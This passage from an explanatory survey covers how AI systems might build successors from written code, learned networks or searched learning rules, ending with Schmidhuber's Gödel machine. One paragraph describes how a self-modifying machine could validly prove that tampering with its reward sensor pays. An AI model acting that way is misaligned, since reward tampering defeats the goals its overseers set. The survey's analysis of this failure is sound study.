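That claim goes further than the observation that people can't say how they recognise a cat, because it is about the function rather than the person writing it. It is an unproven intuition, but a known fact about networks gives it some support. Many networks are built from units that replace negative numbers with zero, and one can rewrite any such network as a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, with exactly the same outputs. The tree may be astronomically large. So if-then rules for counting palm trees do exist, but that doesn't mean anyone could find them without first training the network, or read them afterwards.

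*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the blogger 1a3orn, makes a similar case about language. People can discuss anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so 1a3orn argues that a model that predicts all human text as well as GPT-4 did must encode an understanding of the entire world. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any such model would be hard to interpret at first, whatever it was made of, because the complexity would come from the domain and not from the matrices. Nobody has built a model of that quality from other parts, so the prediction is untested. Even if 1a3orn is right, a reader could still check a huge rule base one statement at a time.

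Part of the claim has a precise version. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Such a predictor $p$ learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it out, and $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the same guesses as $p$. Legg proves that if $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then

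$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. In short, a predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof is short. For any predictor $p$, build a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what $p$ guesses:

$$x_{k+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_k)$$

The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence. But a program can generate the sequence from a copy of $p$ and a short instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, this one must have a complexity above $n$, so $p$ can't be much simpler than $n$. Legg also shows how to build a predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity $n$ and is only slightly longer than $n$, so the bound is close to the best possible.

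The theorem allows the predictor unlimited data and computing time, so neither can make up for a program that is too simple. But it applies equally to rule bases and networks, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. Legg points out that a program that always guesses 0 will learn some immensely complex sequences, namely those that start with a long random string and then continue with zeros forever. The world may contain only some of the possible patterns, and a fairly simple program might do well on those.

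Cole Wyeth connects the theorem with language models in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. A simple algorithm trains a language model, but the complicated trained model then picks up new patterns from the text it is given. Wyeth thinks someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. A well-compressed file looks like noise for a related reason, because any visible regularity could be compressed further. Wyeth labels the essay "intuitive speculation". If it is right, starting a successor from a short program gives an AI system no particular assurance that the successor will be safe.

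### Control programs written from source code

The best reply to these objections is that explicit knowledge can make up for a lack of data. A network trained on 10,000 past positions of the planets will predict their next positions quite well, but an astronomer who knows Newton's laws can work out the orbit of a newly found asteroid from as few as three sightings. Robots often have only a few examples to learn from, as do systems that learn on the job. Buying more chips doesn't help much if each trial takes an hour in the real world, so the bitter lesson may apply less to such tasks.

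Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent the source code of simulated environments, so it could read exactly how each environment responds to an action and what it rewards. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra, wrote a control program, tried it out and revised it. The finished program ran without a language model. The researchers compared it with networks trained by reinforcement learning for 2 to 10 million steps.

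The written programs beat the standard trained controllers on 15 of 16 tasks. In DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door, the programs reached an 80 percent success rate after 1,789 steps in the environment, while DreamerV3, which learns its own model of the environment, needed 400,000. The programs are also readable. For example, one rule for a StarCraft battle makes a unit called a Stalker retreat when the nearest enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few steps after an attack.

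The advantage was smaller where movement is harder to control. A program for a two-legged walker needed 529,773 steps to match a trained controller that had needed 633,333, and DreamerV3 ended up with higher scores on both walking tasks. In a further set of tasks, the agent had the source code and a fixed collection of recordings, but could not try anything out. Zhang and colleagues compare the average scores, on a scale where 100 stands for an expert:

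| Tasks | Written programs | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Using kitchen equipment | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

On one of the running tasks, the agent's program compared better with trained methods when there was less data. Given 1 percent of the recordings, the program scored 41.0, one trained method scored 40.9, and the other five scored between 18.7 and 37.1. With all the recordings, the program improved only to 42.7, while the best trained method reached 49.1. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps early but the gains then level off. The agent's program for the 1 percent case was itself a small learner rather than a set of written rules about running. It fitted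 a curve to the recorded movements with a statistical method called kernel ridge regression.

These results come from simulations whose complete rules fit in a few files of code, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for a real environment such as a kitchen. Most of the tasks also don't require the program to recognize objects in images. LunarLander, for example, gives the program the position and motion of a spacecraft as eight numbers.

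### Writing the rules of a game as code

Without source code, an AI system has to write its own model of how the environment works. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* with ten games, four of which they invented so that no description of them could have been in the training data. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and records of five games. Gemini then had to write a Python program (a "code world model") with functions that compute the legal moves, the result of each move, whether the game has ended, and the score.

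The tests came from the recorded games. If a record showed that a move led to a certain position, the program had to predict that position. When the program failed a test, the language model received the error message and tried again, until every test passed or the budget ran out. To choose a move, the system then ran Monte Carlo tree search on the finished program, with 1,000 simulations per move. This old planning method plays out many continuations and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones.

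In the five games without hidden information, the system beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, and did about as well as the same search running on the game's true code. Card games were harder because the player also has to guess what it can't see. For these, the language model wrote another function that proposes hidden cards and past moves consistent with what the player has observed. The system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games.

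The method fell short on gin rummy. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still predicted only about three quarters of the test positions correctly. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages, each with its own conditions. The system still did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but mainly because Gemini played so badly and often forfeited. Much stronger models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the failure is weak evidence of what current systems can write.

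According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), such programs are appealing because they give the same answer each time, whereas a language model predicting the next position may not, and because people can inspect and replay them separately from the model that wrote them. Researchers have since gone beyond board and card games. *Mind-Studio* (2026) turns Atari games into programs in which objects are variables with attributes, with the clearest gains in Assault and Alien. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent uses code to keep track of what is in a visual world, and a trained video model draws the pictures. This approach is more or less in line with the palm-tree argument, since it leaves the appearance of the scene to a network.

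### Rules that random tests miss

Lehrach and colleagues accept a program when it agrees with recorded games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that this test can fail badly. The experiment used a small board game with a tiebreak rule based on the pieces each side has left. The rule decides only 2.5 percent of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players.

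Language models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the game as code from a description that left out the tiebreak. If the sample of random games also contained no tiebreak, the program passed every test. Such a program was right about at least 98 percent of the positions the search visited, but the missing rule affected the positions that decided games. A player with an equivalent gap in its model won 40.4 percent of 4,800 games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5 percent when both players had the correct rules.

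Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a rule that the writer doesn't know about:

$$\text{danger} = \text{cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

Here $r$ is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, $N$ is the number of games in the test, and the cost is the drop in win rate, which was about 0.09. The factor $(1-r)^N$ is the chance that none of the test games triggers the rule. With the five test games that Lehrach and colleagues used, a rule with $r = 0.025$ would go unnoticed 88 percent of the time. With 100 games, that falls to 8 percent. A rule that comes up once in a million random games would almost certainly go unnoticed in either case.

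More examples did not fix the program. The language models correctly encoded the rules in the description, but they didn't infer the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín calls this translation rather than inference. If this held generally, it would badly weaken the case for written laws where data are scarce, because somebody would have to supply the laws. But the result covers only one family of models and a few small games.

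A better choice of tests did help. In a second game, built by hand to be as misleading as possible, a faulty function for guessing hidden information passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. This suggests that an AI system that writes part of its successor as code should test that code in the situations the successor will steer towards, which may be very different from a random sample. The calls to language models for all the experiments cost about $2 in total.

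### Finding the rules by playing, and Chollet's programme

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so there is no rulebook to translate into a program. The player has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it, preferably in few moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its current theory of a game as a Python program, checks the program against everything it has seen, simplifies it and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

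Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then tested which parts of this design mattered by comparing four versions of the agent. One version only had to keep notes on the game in ordinary text. Another had to write its theory as a program. A third also had to simplify the program from time to time, and a fourth had to check that the program reproduced every past observation exactly. All four could run code at any time. Each played the 25 games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

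The version with exact checking came first in all four settings, sometimes by a small margin and at a much higher cost. Writing a program without checking it did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept plain notes did better than the agent that had to write its theory as code. Using a stronger model or a higher effort setting often made more difference than changing the version. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the note-taking agent completed every level with 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. The agent with exact checking scored higher and completed every level even at a lower effort setting.

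The benefit of a formal model of the game shrank as the language model improved, at least on games this easy. Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, and that the result covers only the public set, which is easier than the hidden ones. The note-taking agent also uses some explicit knowledge, since it keeps notes in English that people can read but no program can check. AI systems may be more likely to write things down this way when nobody requires a formal language.

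In 2025 François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, and Mike Knoop founded a laboratory called Ndea to work on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or requirements, using deep learning as a guide. Chollet reasons that a short program can capture a rule from two or three examples, while a network would need many more. The difficulty is the number of possible programs. For example, a language with 50 operations allows about $10^{17}$ sequences of ten operations. If a trained network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences would be left to test.

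This plan centers on explicit programs but depends on a trained network to make the search feasible, so a successor built this way would be a hybrid. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar combination. Its language models propose changes to programs, and the system uses an automatic score to choose which to keep.

### Turning a trained network into a program

An AI system could also train a network first and then work out what program the network has learned. The best-known example is a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means to add them and keep the remainder after division by 113. The network learned to treat each number as an angle. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ a whole number, it represents $a$ and $b$ by their sines and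 cosines and combines them with a school formula:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It forms $\sin(w(a+b))$ in a similar way. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that depends on

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This score is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network adds the scores for a few frequencies, which makes the correct answer's total clearly the highest.

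A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`, which is exact and takes far less computation than the network's roundabout method. This encourages people who expect AI systems to rewrite themselves as code, because networks' methods for other tasks may be just as wasteful. But addition is an unusually favourable example, since it has a short, exact definition that the researchers knew before they started. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good summary or a funny joke, and for such tasks the network's many small associations may already be close to the most compact method there is.

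In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of trained networks into programs. They trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time, on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their method turned each network's internal states into whole numbers, searched for formulas that connect one state to the next, and wrote the result as Python. It produced a correct program for 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, now several generations old, couldn't solve when asked to write the code directly. The method doesn't work on language models, because their internal states don't reduce to a few whole numbers.

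An AI system could benefit from understanding a network without extracting a complete program from it. It might notice that a circuit, a group of connected units that does one job, uses a clumsy method, and then replace or retrain that part. It could reason about the circuit without classical logic, using linear algebra and probabilities, which suit fuzzy categories better. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* lists some early successes of this kind, such as editing a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and steering a maze-solving network by changing one activation. Editing an entire skill without disturbing others is harder, and training the network a bit more may take less effort.

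Goodfire's *intentional design* sets out a plan for doing this during training. The company, which works on understanding networks, wants to use "interpreter models" to shape what a network learns. It hopes this will let developers give feedback in ordinary language and use fewer examples. It expects most of the early benefit to come after pretraining, the first long stage of training on text, because most of the network's internal structure is in place by then. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story, goes much further. In one of its endings, an AI system comes to understand the algorithms in its own network and cleans them up, which makes it considerably more capable. The story does not give a method for doing this.

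### A prediction that deep learning will disappear

*For the Record* (2023), written anonymously in early 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, states two theses. The weak thesis is that deep learning will not be enough to create a superintelligence. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will contain no deep learning at all, not even a few network layers for processing images, though deep learning may help to design the hardware. The writer set a high bar for superintelligence, with feats such as launching ships to other galaxies, and deliberately gave no argument.

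One reader replied that the strong thesis had less than a 15 percent chance of being true. Another thought that AI systems of roughly human ability would come first and would hesitate to build a superintelligence, because it would endanger them as much as people. A third said the key question was whether an AI system based on machine learning could build a superintelligent successor. If it could, the successor might contain no trained network even though trained networks had designed every part of it.

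The experiments with written programs make the strong thesis look unlikely. The programs did best when they received the environment as a few numbers or symbols. For pictures, *Code World Model* still relies on a trained network, and for a running robot, Codex chose to fit a curve to data. An AI system free to use any tool would have little reason to give up learned vision just to keep its successor purely symbolic. The weak thesis is harder to judge, because a successor could combine a trained network with a lot of written code, and people would disagree about which part was responsible for its success.

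## Learning algorithms found by automated search

Sutton wants people to build in learning methods and leave the rest to data. People still design most of those methods by hand, but some researchers have computers search for them. The result may be a formula a few lines long or a neural network that trains another.

### The rule that changes the weights

The simplest way to train a network applies this formula at every step:

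$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight at step $t$, and the gradient $g_t$ measures how quickly the error on the current batch of data grows as that weight grows. The learning rate $\alpha$ scales the change in the weight. For example, a weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.78.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, write the general case with a function $U$ in place of the fixed product:

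$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t, \ldots)$$

The dots stand for anything else the training program keeps track of, such as averages of past gradients. A choice of $U$ is called an optimizer. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square, and uses

$$U = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

so that a weight with small but steady gradients still moves. AdamW also pulls every weight slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay.

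*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search for whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. The search changed programs at random and kept those that did best on small tasks. It found neural networks trained by gradient descent. When researchers started it from an existing algorithm and the task called for fast learning, it added a learning rate that shrinks over time. Because these were toy problems, the results showed that such a search can work but didn't give developers anything they needed.

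### Lion, a formula found by search

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimizer than AdamW, starting from AdamW itself. They wrote each optimizer as a list of statements, each applying one of 45 mathematical functions. The search kept 1,000 programs. It repeatedly picked two at random, copied the better one, and changed the copy by inserting a statement, deleting one, or altering an input. The copy then replaced the oldest program. By comparison, the best of two million randomly sampled programs was still much worse than AdamW.

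The team scored each program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. They avoided about 90 percent of this work by recognising programs that compute the same thing. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. Many programs did well only on the small models, so the team tested the promising ones on tasks 10 times larger, and then 100 times larger.

The program they chose was cluttered. One line computed a hyperbolic cosine that the program never used, and two others could go without making the results worse. Three more lines squared an average $m$, took the square root and divided $m$ by the result, which is a roundabout way to find its sign:

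$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}} = \frac{m}{|m|} = \text{sign}(m)$$

Two averaging steps with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1 became a single step with $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$. The result is Lion:

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. If the average $m$ is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2, then $c$ is $0.45 - 0.2 = 0.25$, which is positive, so the weight goes down by $\eta$ (ignoring the decay). A gradient of −200 would make $c$ negative and move the weight up, but still only by $\eta$.

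Lion raised the accuracy of one image classifier from 75.5 to 77.4 percent. On a larger image collection, it matched AdamW with as little as a fifth of the computation. The gains for language models were less clear. Chen and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, using either Lion or Adafactor, a relative of Adam. They found no difference in how well the models predicted text, though those trained with Lion scored slightly higher on other language tasks. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one average per weight instead of two. Training one image model took 8 chips with Lion and at least 16 with AdamW.

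The hand-designed optimizer signSGD already used the sign of the gradient, so the search mainly added the way Lion averages gradients. A separate evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also produced sign-based updates, but kept Adam's scaling terms. Lion's update rule is also short enough for people to repair. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, which can keep some models from converging. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a version of Lion that uses the smoother arctangent instead.

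### VeLO, a network as the optimizer

VeLO uses a trained network as $U$. For each block of weights, a recurrent network takes as input statistics about the gradients, the current error, and how much of the training is over. It produces the weights of a tiny second network. This second network has two hidden layers of four units each and computes the update for every weight in the block.

To train VeLO, Metz and colleagues changed its weights slightly at random, had it train a model to the end, and checked whether the model's final error had gone down. They repeated this on a great many different tasks, most of them small. The training took about 4,000 chip-months, roughly forty times as much as the search for Lion, although the chips were not all the same kind.

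VeLO beat Adam on all 83 small test tasks, even though the team had tuned Adam's learning rate and had not tuned VeLO. On about half of the tasks, it was more than four times as fast. It had also learned to start with small steps and to shrink them again near the end, a schedule that people normally program by hand.

These advantages faded on models unlike those VeLO had been trained to optimize. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, and very few of its training tasks used models even 5 percent that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse per training step than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO's batches were four times larger. When VeLO was used with one method of training a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned only to stand still.

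Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers on four larger tasks. VeLO didn't consistently outperform the hand-designed optimizers, even though they used their default settings. Users must also specify how many steps the training will last, and this number mattered a lot. VeLO reached the training target in time on one task only when given 75 percent of the expected number of steps, and on another only when given the full number.

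Neither Lion nor VeLO became the standard for large language models. *RSI-Opt* (2026) lists Adam, AdamW, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon as established optimizers, and people designed all five. Among open models, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) used AdamW and Kimi K2 (2025) used a version of Muon. Companies with closed models mostly don't disclose which optimizer they use. Muon treats each block of averaged gradients as a matrix and sets its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space, to roughly 1. Lion does something similar to individual numbers, so the search that produced it was at least exploring a useful kind of algorithm.

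### DiscoRL, a learned rule for learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer has more to decide, because a reward doesn't tell the agent what it should have done. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward $r$ just received plus the value of the best action in the next situation $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. People worked out this target from theory. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, a summary of their article in *Nature*, describe how they had a network learn what to use instead.

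This "meta-network" takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and determines what the agent should change. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the meta-network can find its own use for them. In simplified form, the training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta)$$

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta R(\theta')$$

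One update changes the agent's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L_\eta$, which the meta-network defines. Another changes the meta-network's weights $\eta$ so that the agents it trains earn more reward $R$. Many agents train in parallel, each in its own environment. The meta-network starts out random, so the way the agents learn is random at first too.

The team trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, gives its score as 13.86, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, relative to human play. Disco57 then trained new agents in two sets of environments it had not seen, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The team added these environments to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL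 beats or competes with the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, and that it improves with more varied environments.

Outside tests are less flattering. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used the released Disco103 and DQN to train small agents on six games for 4 million steps each. The agents received short lists of numbers instead of images. Average scores, where higher is better, were:

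| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than an algorithm from 2015 on four of six games, so it isn't obviously a general improvement. But the comparison puts Disco103 at a disadvantage, because it had learned to train large image-reading networks over at least 20 million steps. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the ranking of Disco, another learned method and a standard algorithm also changed with the game and the scale of the rewards.

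Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, calls the work impressive but points out that people defined the space of rules the meta-network can express. A radically different kind of reinforcement learning lies outside that space, and people would need new ideas to extend it. The method also improves the rule through many small, successive adjustments, and Lehman thinks this is unlikely to lead to endless innovation. He names language models that write code as an obvious alternative.

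### Language models that rewrite training code

Several projects in 2026 searched for learning rules automatically and produced them as code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a search over executable programs can reach fundamentally different rules, which a search over the weights of an update network can't. In *OPTScientist* (2026), several agents propose optimizers for language models as typed programs, in which every value has a declared kind. In *RSI-Opt*, agents choose and combine existing optimizers during a training run.

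*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results. A language model rewrites up to five parts of a working reinforcement-learning program, at first one at a time and later several together. Every candidate gets a short training run, the better ones get longer runs, and only five finalists get the full million steps with three random starts. This reduced the computing time for a search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to about 87.

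The rewritten programs scored higher than the originals on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32 to 84 percent for the three algorithms tested. But the originals were the team's own standard versions. When the search started from stronger open-source programs on nine tasks, the median gain was 2.6 percent. On four of those tasks, the program evolved from the team's own version scored below the unmodified open-source program. The largest reported gain, a factor of 363, came from a task where the original had barely learned anything and the results varied enormously between random starts.

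Having the rules as code did help the researchers. Li and colleagues found that 16 of the 17 winning programs for one algorithm had replaced the squared error with a loss that reacts less strongly to outliers. The exception was a program for a four-legged robot, which had improved by only 1.4 percent. The researchers could see from its code, but not from its score alone, that three of its parts had not changed, so they suspected that the search had stalled rather than that the task had reached its limit. They restarted from a stronger program and improved on it by 27.3 percent. The search still used scores to choose which programs to keep, and no one had to prove that a new rule was better.

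### Choosing between a formula and a learned rule

A formula is open to analysis before anyone runs it. Without weight decay, each weight in Lion moves by at most $\eta$ per step. With a constant learning rate, it follows that after $T$ steps

$$|w_T - w_0| \le \eta\,T$$

With Lion at a learning rate of 0.0001, no weight can move by more than 1 over 10,000 steps, whatever the data. Nobody can read a limit like this off VeLO's weights, so Metz and colleagues had to measure its steps, and they found that the sizes differed by up to a factor of a million. Lion's limit is guaranteed, but it doesn't show whether the trained model will be any good.

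Formulas also tend to need little compute, though this matters little for large language models. Computing the gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With a batch of 3 million tokens, that is 18 million operations per weight, so a learned update that added a few hundred more would barely increase the total. Saving memory, as Lion does, matters more.

The strongest practical reason to prefer a formula is that it usually transfers better to larger models. Lion's sign function works the same way at any model size, while a network like VeLO may behave unpredictably on gradients unlike those in its training. However, Chen and colleagues also found many formulas that worked only on small models.

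A learned rule makes more sense where people don't know what the formula should contain. This is often true in reinforcement learning, where Disco103 can use predictions that no one thought to define. A learned rule can also keep improving with more computation and more environments, consistent with the Bitter Lesson, and it may need less tuning by hand. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), tuning two settings made almost no difference to Disco103's performance on two multi-agent tasks, while the estimated gains for a hand-designed competitor were larger but uncertain. Good evidence on the choice is scarce, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

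An AI system could train a network first and derive an explicit formula from it later. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers trained a network to serve as one part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the "drift" function, which limits how far each update changes the agent's behaviour. They then studied what the network had learned and wrote a new formula based on it, which did as well as the best existing methods in a set of simulated robot tasks. Doing this for the whole of Disco103 would be much harder, but AI systems that are better than people at analysing networks might manage it.

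## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

Eurisko kept rules that won simulated battles, and the search that produced Lion kept programs that trained small models well. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, proposed a much stricter test. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

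### Axioms about the machine and its world

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary program, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for better software. It starts from six kinds of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. For example, the number that marks the next instruction goes up by 1 at each step unless a certain bit calls for a jump.
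- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the value of certain inputs. One might add 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to what the machine does.
- Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
- Initial-state axioms list what is in memory at the start, including the program itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
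- Utility axioms define what the machine should maximise.

A typical utility function is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the machine's last step. $E_\mu$ is the average under $\mu$, a probability distribution over what the environment might do. Slow software lowers the total because it leaves fewer steps for earning rewards.

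The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs out of a few fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. No instruction can add an invalid step, so the machine doesn't need to check the finished proof. Another instruction reads part of the machine's memory and records its contents as a theorem with a time stamp. This lets the machine use its observations in proofs and establish a program's output by running it.

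### The target theorem

A proof technique can also write a candidate program, called switchprog, which may overwrite all of the machine's software. Before the machine runs it, the searcher must prove

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a bit of memory that is initially 0, and setting it to 1 starts the new program. The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same memory, but with this bit set as shown". The formula means that the machine can expect more reward from time $t_1$ onwards if it starts the new program than if it keeps its present software and continues to search. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the searcher has proved this statement about rewards, a built-in routine checks that $t_1$ hasn't passed, sets the bit to 1, and starts the new program.

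The new program can make small or large changes. Schmidhuber's examples include changing the proof searcher's share of computing time and spending 10 years of a 100-year life on building faster hardware. If the best action is to press the same lever forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher.

A Gödel machine can also change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile under the current one. This prevents it from swapping its goal for an easier one, but it doesn't help if the original goal was badly written. For example, if the axioms define reward by two input bits, and the machine could set both bits permanently to 1 by tampering with a sensor, then a proof that tampering brings more reward would be valid.

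### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written formally, every change made in this way is "globally optimal". By this he means that starting the new program has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine examines one candidate at a time, but it won't accept a small gain if waiting for a larger one has higher utility, because the right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the machine would do if it didn't switch, including any better program it would find later.

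For example, suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 units of reward per hour. It has a candidate that would earn 12 per hour, and if it keeps searching for another 20 hours, it will find one that earns 20 per hour.

| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Wait 20 hours for the better program | 20 × 10 + 80 × 20 = 1,800 |
| Switch now to a version that deletes the searcher | 100 × 12 = 1,200 |
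| Switch now to a version that keeps the searcher, then switch again | 20 × 12 + 80 × 20 = 1,840 |

Of the two versions, the target theorem is true only for the one that doesn't delete the searcher. Schmidhuber likewise expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones.

"Globally optimal" is still a narrower claim than it sounds. If the searcher would need a thousand years to find the better program, even the version that deletes the searcher counts as globally optimal, because continuing the search would gain nothing within the machine's lifetime. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change, since a machine that never finds a proof satisfies it too.

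The guarantee depends on the axioms being true, not just consistent. Axioms that leave out memory errors can be consistent and still lead the machine to adopt a program that fails on real hardware. Schmidhuber suggests describing unreliable hardware with probabilities, but then the machine can derive only statements that hold with some probability. Someone also has to supply the utility function, and there is still none for a general-purpose language model.

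### A faster subroutine

Faster code is the most favourable case. Suppose a machine has $10^{12}$ steps left and earns one unit of reward per task. Each task takes 1,000 steps, 400 of them in a sorting routine. A candidate program would replace this routine with one that takes 200 steps, and the installation would take a million steps. The expected totals are

$$\frac{10^{12}}{1{,}000} = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10^{12}-10^{6}}{800} = 1{,}249{,}998{,}750$$

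To prove the target theorem, the searcher has to show that the new routine always returns the same result as the old one, in 200 steps. Both facts can follow from the hardware axioms and the code. The searcher also has to show that nothing else in the software depends on the old timing and that enough tasks will arrive. If only 900 million tasks ever arrive, both versions complete them all and the strict inequality fails. For such cases, Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version of the theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which lets the machine make any change it can prove does no harm.

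The searcher doesn't have to compute either total, only to show which is larger. But it first has to find the proof. It gives each proof technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$ in advance. With ten possible instructions, a technique of length $l$ might get $10^{-l}$. The searcher then works in rounds, doubling the total time from one round to the next and dividing it among the techniques in proportion to their probabilities. If $w$ needs $f$ steps to write out the proof, the search takes roughly

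$$\frac{f}{P(w)}$$

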